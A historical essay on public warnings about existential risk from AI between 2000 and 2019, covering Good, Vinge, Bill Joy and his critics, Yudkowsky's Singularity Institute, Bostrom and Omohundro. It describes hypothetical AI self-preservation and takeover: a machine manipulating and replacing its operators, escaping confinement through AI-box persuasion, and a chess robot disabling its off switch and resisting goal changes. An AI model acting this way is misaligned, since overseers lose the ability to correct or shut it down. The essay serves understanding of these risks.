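# Warnings of an existential threat from artificial intelligence: technology leaders and researchers, 2000 to 2019

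## What the warnings claimed, and the words they used

Between 2000 and 2019, a number of technologists, physicists and artificial intelligence researchers warned the public that machines more intelligent than people might one day take control of the world from them or end human life. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the case in a magazine essay in 2000, and by 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had each voiced some version of it. Most of the reasoning goes back to a paper that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, and much of the imagery to a talk that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave in 1993.

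A few terms recur throughout. *Superintelligence* means a machine, or other mind, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a very high threshold, a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Human-level machine intelligence*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a much lower threshold, met by AI that can do most human intellectual work about as well as people. An *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea of how AI might move quickly from human level to superintelligence, through machines that design better machines. The *singularity* is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction, though writers disagree about what the word covers. *Existential risk*, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced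 in 2002, covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future in which people survive, well fed but in the care of machines, could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper opens on a hopeful note: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, holds that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Much of what follows is a theory of how brains and machines might represent meaning. The famous argument takes up only a few lines, and with the steps that Chalmers fills in it runs like this:

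1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than people do.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the new one is better than the first.
4. The new machine can do the same again, and so can its successor. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.
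5. People need never invent anything else, provided that the first machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good needed several assumptions to get from the top of this list to the bottom, and he defended few of them.

He says that machine design is an intellectual activity and assumes, without saying so, that it mainly requires intellect. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding objects that new machines come from a large system, not from human ingenuity alone, since even a brilliant chip designer has to wait for a factory to make the chips.

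Good also assumed that returns to improvement do not shrink. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for opponents to attack. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after a hundred generations they are nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the machine that began the series. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, as in an example Chalmers gives, there is no explosion, because intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

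Chalmers leans towards the explosion, partly on the ground that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person produced a very large difference in what they designed (a computer, against nothing of importance). This is thin evidence because, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out, it comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up their regular doublings between 1971 and 2014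 only by adding labour and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks limit growth further. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster without limit and the remaining tenth cannot go faster at all, the whole speeds up at most ten times.

Thorstad's figures come from human research, but he argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who works on a problem. That seems right, but he is arguing against growth in intelligence by several orders of magnitude, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. A machine probably wouldn't need to be a thousand times as clever as people to be very hard to control, so someone could reject Good's intelligence explosion and still keep much of the worry.

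Good's assumption that the machine would be docile matters most for the later warnings. Chalmers and Thorstad both quote his passage but stop before that clause. Good himself took it seriously. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. The 1959 passage is reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the pseudonymous lukeprog (2012) on the web forum Less Wrong. By 1970 Good had an answer for those who proposed simply to keep control of the power switch. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. This is already the *control problem* of how to make sure that a system more capable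 than its makers does what they want.

Good (1962) had remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. If so, his own argument might fail at its first step, even if the machine were able to design its successor.

### Vinge, Moravec and the date

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge, who adopted his argument, predicted a later date and was more pessimistic about the outcome.

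In *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. To forestall the joke that AI is always thirty years away, he added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on hardware's steady progress.

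Vinge thought events would move very fast after that. People solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected the new minds to outpace people in the same way. He wrote that the change could run away "beyond any hope of control", and that a "Posthuman era" might begin within months or even days after the first such mind awoke. Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening, since the new minds might instead treat people as people now treat animals.

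Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent this. He argued that even if governments understood and feared the threat, a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He did not believe that locking the machine up would work either. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He also argued that any rules built into the machine's mind that were strict enough to work would make it less able than rivals without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

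Vinge's image of the fast-thinking prisoner is vivid, and later writers repeatedly returned to the theme of confinement. But the image relies on readers to assume that a machine, like a human prisoner, would want to leave. Vinge gives no reason in that passage why a machine would want to leave, or want anything at all. The argument from instrumental goals, which came in the following decade, was an attempt to supply one.

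For the hardware, Vinge relied in part on Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does, then extrapolated from the rate at which computers were improving to the year they would match it. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

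The range is wide because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. One minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers of the day had at least a thousandth of a brain's power. Another conjectured that single neurons do far more than most people believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about twenty years, in 2012, and the larger one in about sixty-six, in 2058. Vinge admitted that if the larger gap was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware progress could stall before machines could take over the design work.

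A more basic difficulty is that a computer can be as powerful as a brain without being a mind. Chalmers thinks the history of AI shows that software is the bigger bottleneck, so he gives hardware trends little weight in predicting dates. Vinge had partly conceded this, since he expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive only after hardware had well surpassed the brain's power.

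### Two meanings of "singularity"

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which the usual rules no longer apply. Some writers took it more literally. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the internet and later a central figure in this history. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that machines as intelligent as people take over the work of doubling it. The machines need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed is infinite. Physical law rules this out, as Chalmers notes, but allows speeds far beyond anything human. Yudkowsky later withdrew the argument.

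Most readers met the word "singularity" through the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who meant something gentler by it than Vinge did. Bostrom (2009) summarises Kurzweil's view that technological progress is still accelerating and that exponential trends in a number of fields point to a singularity before the middle of this century. In Kurzweil's account, people gradually merge with their machines, so the superintelligent beings at the end of the process are more or less ourselves. The subtitle of his 2005 book refers to humans transcending biology. Vinge emphasises the break, after which old models of the world stop working and people may have no part to play. Some audiences could therefore take the word as a promise and others as a threat.

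Speed accounts for much of the difference. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "soft takeoff", which lasts years, from a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec for the soft kind and saw many reasons for hope if it happened that way. He thought a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. He also called the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

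Even so, Vinge did not consider merging with machines a complete answer. He had examined the idea in 1993, calling it intelligence amplification, in the hope that it would be safer. He concluded that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals with fangs and talons.

### Will it happen, when, and would it be dangerous?

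Speakers in this history often conflate whether superintelligence will come, when it will come, and whether it would be dangerous. *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, similarly separated an "Explosion thesis" from an "Unfriendliness thesis". Each question calls for different evidence. Hardware trends are evidence about the date, but not about what goals a machine would have. Good's mistaken forecast of superintelligence in the twentieth century is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but it doesn't resolve his worry about whether the machine would be docile.

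Someone who shares Kurzweil's outlook can be quite sure that superintelligence will arrive and expect the result to be good. Chalmers was concerned even though he did not expect human-level AI soon. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and he framed his argument in terms of centuries. Yet he listed "an end to the human race" among the possible results, and held that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was reason enough to think about how to influence the outcome.

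A person could believe in the danger and still favor building intelligent machines. In 1988 Moravec wrote that such machines "threaten our existence" and recommended building them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that only a bigger and more competent culture would survive it.

Turing and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky voiced the worry without calling for action. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. Minsky touched on related fears in a 1984 afterword to one of Vinge's stories. According to lukeprog, however, Good suggested in 1970 that someone start an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

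## Bill Joy's essay and its critics, 2000 to 2003

Good hoped in 1970 that people would soon discuss how to keep intelligent machines safe. The first sizable public discussion began thirty years later, when Bill Joy warned in *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of Wired magazine for April 2000, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might together cause human extinction.

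Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer maker. As a student at Berkeley he had written software that grew into the university's version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped create the Java programming language. He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, as Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, reminded readers that summer.

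### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dates his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was defending his forecast that people would merge with their machines, and the philosopher John Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear an inventor he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Even if Searle was right, his point should not have been much comfort, since a machine doesn't need to be conscious to displace people.

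Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about a world in which machines do everything better than people. Kaczynski's name appears only on the page after the passage. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

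Kaczynski considers two cases. In the first, people let machines make all their own decisions. People hand over decisions gradually because the machines decide better, until the systems are too complex for anyone to run and switching them off would amount to suicide. This can happen without people surrendering power all at once or machines seizing it. In the second, people keep control, but it is held by a small elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate the rest, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or look after them like domestic animals.

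Joy found support for this in a newer book by Moravec, whose earlier hardware projections Vinge had used. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in northern competitors. He reasons that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Governments could delay this with taxes and laws, perhaps for a long time.

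Joy mentions neither Good nor Vinge, and his essay does not describe an intelligence explosion. This makes his case stronger in one respect. Vinge's imprisoned machine has to want to escape, but Kaczynski's argument requires only that machines be useful, and Moravec's only that they be competitive. Doubting that machines would ever have ambitions of their own therefore does not answer Kaczynski's argument or Moravec's.

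Joy's case that such machines were coming is much weaker. Until 1999 he had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Colleagues then persuaded him that molecular electronics could extend it for another thirty years, making the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which is about what twenty doublings, one every eighteen months, would give. He concluded that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that from there it would be "only a small step to a robot species". He says almost nothing about who would write the software, although he had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable and admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

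### Self-replication and relinquishment

Joy opens the essay with robots but gives them a modest part of it. In discussing his three technologies, he gives four paragraphs to robotics, eight to genetic engineering and about fourteen to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. His most concrete disasters are also biological or nanotechnological, such as a plague released by a terrorist, an army or a careless laboratory, or "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that reduces the biosphere to dust.

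Joy grouped the three technologies together because they could replicate themselves, so one robot, microbe or nanoscale machine could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so small groups or even individuals could do enormous harm. He also argued that governments had developed nuclear weapons largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had nothing to gain by publicising the dangers.

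Joy's main argument fits biology best and AI worst, so a reader it convinced could reasonably have come away worried about germs and not very worried about machines. Microbes already copy themselves. A robot would need parts, power and some sort of factory to do so, and in 2000 no terrorist could have built an intelligent one from freely available knowledge, because nobody knew how. A computer program copies itself far more easily than a robot, but Joy, who had worked on networks for most of his career, thought runaway copying inside computers would at worst crash machines and networks. Kaczynski's and Moravec's arguments don't depend on self-replication.

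Joy considers two ways to escape the danger and rejects both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the problem with them. Eric Drexler, whose books had popularised nanotechnology, proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thinks nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere. The only alternative he sees is *relinquishment*, which means giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and, with it, the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

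Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, and a code of conduct for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

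The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Governments were also giving up weapons that few companies wanted to sell, whereas Joy stressed how much money the new technologies would make. He also never specifies which AI research should stop. He planned to keep working to make software more reliable, and to stop only if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous.

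### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, Joy defended relinquishment in front of some of the people he had quoted, at a public symposium at Stanford titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it and invited Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, Kevin Kelly of Wired, and the inventors of genetic algorithms and genetic programming, John Holland and John Koza. An eyewitness report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts the audience at 700 to 800. According to the report, Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He did not want another debate about whether machines could be conscious, so he picked people who were already open to the idea.

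Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment, according to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000): without research, people argue from misinformation; "bad guys" will get the technology anyway; and the technology can save lives, which Joy had already granted in his essay.

Moravec pressed the second of these points hardest, using Joy's own premises. In his talk, transcribed on organism.earth as *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he reasons that if the technologies need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale, the possibility of stopping them is "essentially zero". Competition makes stopping them harder still, because a company that improves a process even slightly grows at the expense of one that doesn't. Vinge had argued much the same in 1993. Moravec's objection is probably the best anyone made to Joy, because the features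 that make the technologies so dangerous in Joy's account also make a ban on them very hard to enforce. Joy describes verification as "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", which expresses a hope more than it sets out a plan.

Moravec proposed instead letting society grow defences, as organisms grew immune systems. He noted that the recipe for dynamite had long been in books and that society coped with the occasional bomber. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, he argued, but a thousand times as many people would work to defeat it as had created it. Kurzweil suggested that human communication, for example over the internet, could serve as a similar immune system.

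Joy's essay contains a fairly good answer to this. The technologies he feared could copy themselves, which dynamite cannot do, and a defence that begins only after the first disaster is no help if that disaster is bad enough. Holland made a similar point when he told the audience that the major thing was to avoid big mistakes, meaning those from which nobody can recover. He wanted bodies that would regulate the work and promote discussion of its dangers. He also doubted the timetable, since he saw no sign that software was doubling in effectiveness every eighteen months. Kelly compared robots to children, whom their makers should train to be good citizens and eventually let go. This was about as close as anyone came to the control problem, and Kaplan records nothing about how the training might work.

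Joy did not persuade the audience. Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all software and hardware development, and everyone laughed. But within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained development of everything was probably naive.

### What Joy left out: society and software

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied on 13 April with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), which accuses Joy of tunnel vision. Forecasters in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed the industry to a crawl. More recently, consumer boycotts had checked genetically modified food when it looked unstoppable. Brown and Duguid argue that futurists overlook such forces and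 so count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step on a path made all the others trivial.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their argument, Brown and Duguid (2001) apply it to self-replication. Thomas Malthus's argument implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large as in his own day and food production only nine times as large. In fact the population grew about sixfold and food kept pace. Brown and Duguid argue that replicators, too, depend on their surroundings. A seaweed can overrun a stretch of sea floor where nothing eats it, but an artificial replicator would start out weak and need a carefully controlled environment, which people could take away. They also warn that exaggerating a threat can do harm if it leads governments to treat civil liberties as a luxury, a concern that applies directly to the inspections Joy proposed.

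But Joy did not leave society out altogether. Much of his essay is about markets, arms races and treaties, and the inspection regime he asks for is the sort of institution that Brown and Duguid recommend. They describe his remedy mainly as individual scientists refusing dangerous work, which is only one part of it. Their examples also come from products that companies wanted to sell openly, and a consumer boycott would not deter someone who wanted to release a plague.

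Brown and Duguid's argument is stronger on robots. In 2000 no robot could learn in any significant way, and computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the common sense of a five-year-old. At Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT, experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and Brown and Duguid report that the collective answer was zero. That answer was remarkably confident for a question with no time limit. The description of robots was fair at the time, but it is evidence about when they might displace people rather than whether they will, and it no longer applies once machines can learn.

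Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who would take up the subject again in 2014, went for the same weak spot as an engineer. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacks a set of beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". It culminates in the expectation that computers will become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, and Lanier thought that a large number of his friends and colleagues held some version of it. He accepts that hardware improves exponentially. His objection is that software doesn't:

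- Twice as large a problem usually takes much more than twice as long to solve. Lanier's laptop of 1990 indexed its files in about an hour, and his far faster laptop of 2000 needed all night, because it held so much more.
- Software is brittle, so that a small fault can stop the whole program. Large systems also fill up with old code that nobody can easily change.
- Somebody has to write the first program that is clever enough to design its successor, and people had given no sign of being able to. Researchers had spent over a decade trying to evolve software instead, with only isolated successes.
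- In every system he knew of, the parts that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Lanier's own forecast was a planet of help desks, on which almost everyone works at keeping the computers running.

Joy would have agreed with much of this. He too called software fragile, but he took the fragility as a reason to expect that a future full of intelligent machines would go wrong. His conclusion is compatible with Lanier's, since bad software could delay such machines and also make them more dangerous when they came. Lanier gives reasons to doubt that they would come soon, but no reason to think they would be safe if someone did learn to write the software.

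Other doubters' arguments had the same limitation. Raj Reddy, the founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that none of the forecasts of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he explained that he could not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. This objection would hold only as long as investors stayed reluctant. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) argued that nobody can predict AI because it requires new science and not just new engineering, which would also mean that nobody could be sure it was far away.

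### Critics who shared the fear

Kurzweil was closer to Joy than his joke at Stanford suggests. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he rejects relinquishment but shares Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies, and calls the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos short-sighted for doubting that faster chips would lead to smarter ones. Joy quotes Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would take a totalitarian state to enforce and would drive the work underground, into less responsible hands. He did accept narrow bans, for instance on machines that can replicate in the natural environment, which applied Joy's principle to some of nanotechnology but did not restrict AI research.

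Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, agreed more with Joy about the danger. On a short University of Michigan web page, *The End of the World*, he wrote that human-level AI working at electronic speeds could take over its own development and move far beyond people before they could respond. This is Good's argument, which Joy had not used, and Kuipers's reading list includes both Vinge and Joy. He thought the threat was real and expected that solutions and "countervailing forces" existed, though he did not describe any particular solution on the page. He also held that computer scientists had a responsibility to inform themselves.

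Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and later a founder of a Cambridge centre for studying existential risks, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He gave present civilisation on Earth no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. This was a personal judgement covering everything from nuclear war to accidents in physics laboratories, so it shows very little about how dangerous he thought AI was. Biology seems to have worried him most in the short term, since he bet that bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people by 2020.

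### Much attention, no institution

The press took up Joy's essay quickly. In July 2000 Karin described the "buzz" around it and a CNN segment in which Joy explained his concerns. In November the magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its Influence List for the year, which prompted Kilty (2000) to read the essay and rebut it point by point in *Bill Joy's Fears*. Wired printed Lanier's manifesto in December, and a reader on the discussion site MetaFilter (2000) welcomed it as an antidote to Joy. Some of the interest arose because Joy had published in Wired, which had promoted digital technology for most of a decade. Brown and Duguid thought the magazine's turn to warning was an important moment in itself. Reporters who went to see the robots were less impressed, and the New York Times headed its September report on humanoid robots "Can Robots Rule the World? Not Yet."

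The debate over Joy's essay produced no lasting organisation or research programme on AI, and Joy did not try to found one. He asked for "a much larger discussion", raised the issues twice at Aspen Institute events, and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences add them to its work with the Pugwash conferences on arms control. Biology and nanotechnology already had institutions that could take up such a discussion. Brown and Duguid cite the National Institutes of Health's guidelines for research on recombinant DNA and the nanotechnology guidelines that Drexler's Foresight Institute had modelled on them, but name no equivalent for AI.

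Relinquishment also gave sympathetic researchers nothing to work on. Those who accepted Joy's conclusion had a reason to leave the field, whereas believing that the control problem might have a solution would have given them a reason to study it, and perhaps to raise money and hire others.

The biggest obstacle to Joy's warning about AI was probably that so few people both expected intelligent machines soon and feared them. Those who expected them, such as Kurzweil, Moravec and Kelly, mostly looked forward to them, while those who disliked the prospect, such as Lanier, mostly did not believe in it. Joy did both, but he was new to AI and was also worried about two other technologies.

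## The first organisations devoted to AI risk, 2000 to 2008

The first organisation to work on the danger of AI originally aimed to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that the machine he had planned to build would have killed everyone. By 2008, he and a few philosophers were treating AI as a separate danger from the biotechnology and nanotechnology with which Joy had grouped it.

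### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology as much as Joy did but drew the opposite conclusion. In early 1999 he told an internet mailing list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival. A satirical forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces the message. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a superhuman AI. He believed people could survive only with the help of a greater-than-human mind, so he was not "being picky about what kind of Singularity" he would accept.

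*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself and so start Good's intelligence explosion. Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software, as they had with Linux. Companies would help develop it because it made their own software cheaper to write, and Silicon Valley millionaires would fund a nonprofit institute to finish the job by 2010, or preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

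According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky published the plan on 1 January 2000, three months before Joy's essay. Joy wanted to stop the dangerous research, while Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence in place before the weapons arrived. His plan made sense only if the superintelligence was less dangerous than the weapons, an assumption he had not yet examined closely. In October 2000 the Institute said on its website that the new minds would be friendly to humanity if they followed its design. It guessed that its AI would surpass people in about 2008 or 2010.

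### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes how one might design a benevolent AI and how its psychology might differ from a human's. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AI designed to remain benevolent as it grows more capable. The book-length document concerns the structure of a goal system more than the goals that belong in it (Alignment Forum, *Creating Friendly AI*).

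At first this precaution did not change the plan. The Singularity Institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. In his announcement, which the Foresight Institute posted as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky still wrote that the charity's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, explains what changed his mind. In 2001 he recommended Friendly AI only to be on the safe side, and was unsure whether a superintelligence could really do something as pointless as turning everything within reach into paperclips. Then, while working on a science fiction story, he imagined a physical device that forces events towards a particular outcome without thinking at all. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this third example showed him what they had in common. He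 called it an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a small region of what is possible. On this view, an intelligence takes in information, predicts where each action would lead, and picks the action whose result scores highest on whatever scale its makers have built in, so the same intelligence with a different scale would steer towards a different outcome.

He looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and saw that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

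This account is a memoir by someone who admits that he is unsure of the order of events. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final stage to 2003. Yudkowsky had stopped expecting a superintelligence to follow human morality on its own, so he thought someone would have to give it the right goals. No experiment or new machine prompted this change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the goal should be whatever people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but he had no method for computing it.

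The Institute still planned to build the AI itself. Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to this approach in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Legg argued that making an AI safe would take longer than making one that works, so a small group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not finish first, and its work would be unlikely to affect anything. Yudkowsky replied that benevolence can't be added to a finished machine, because it rules out many ways of building the machine in the first place. He added that the people who warned him about losing the race were going ahead without understanding even the basic problems. If both men were right, the first group to build such an AI would probably not have made it safe.

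Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He played the captive machine in a typed conversation, and a volunteer who believed he could refuse to release it played the gatekeeper. Timelines lists three games between 2002 and 2005, and each gatekeeper let the machine out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and later admitted to losing two more games. A few unpublished games among acquaintances can't show much about superintelligence, but they suggest that a resolve to say no is a poor safeguard even against a person.

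The Institute remained small. It launched a programming language for AI in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, when Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and for "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract programmers by writing a book about rationality. In early 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match other donations up to a total of $100,000. Thiel joined its board of advisors in February 2006 and remained an important donor until 2015.

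### Bostrom and the Oxford institute

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of how likely he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, then nuclear war, then the world being a simulation that someone shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, just ahead of an engineered disease. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

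Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. In a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes, he reasons that people will have to face its dangers eventually. A superintelligence could help them develop defences against nanotechnology sooner, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument works if the danger from AI is the same whenever AI arrives. But if more research on the control problem would reduce the danger, there is a case for delay, and in 2002 hardly anyone had started on that research.

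The following year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories because its top goal is to make paperclips. He also argued that a good goal should last if the machine's makers get it right at the start, because a machine that wants to help people will not choose to become one that doesn't.

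In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, with money from James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes safety work in these years as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Bostrom belonged to that movement and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But his institute studied many kinds of catastrophe and had a university's backing. In 2008 it held a conference and surveyed the participants about the chances of each kind. That year Oxford University Press also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book has a chapter each on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, the last written by Yudkowsky.

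### Why a chess machine might resist its owner

Vinge had assumed that a captive machine would want to get out. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Starting with the example of a chess-playing robot, he argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal will try to stay switched on, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goal unchanged, unless its designers take care to prevent it.

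Suppose the robot judges every plan by the number of games it expects to win, and has no fear of death or interest in power. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off now. Disabling the switch would take as long as winning one game, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the owner will use the switch is greater than one in a thousand.

By the same reasoning, the robot has grounds to acquire more computing power, which would let it look further ahead in each game, and money, which would let it buy more computers. Because its goal counts only wins, it has no reason to leave other people's computers alone. It would also resist an owner who wanted to convert it to draughts, since it would then win no games of chess. Bostrom's hopeful point therefore applies to bad goals too, because a machine would protect a bad goal just as well as a good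 one.

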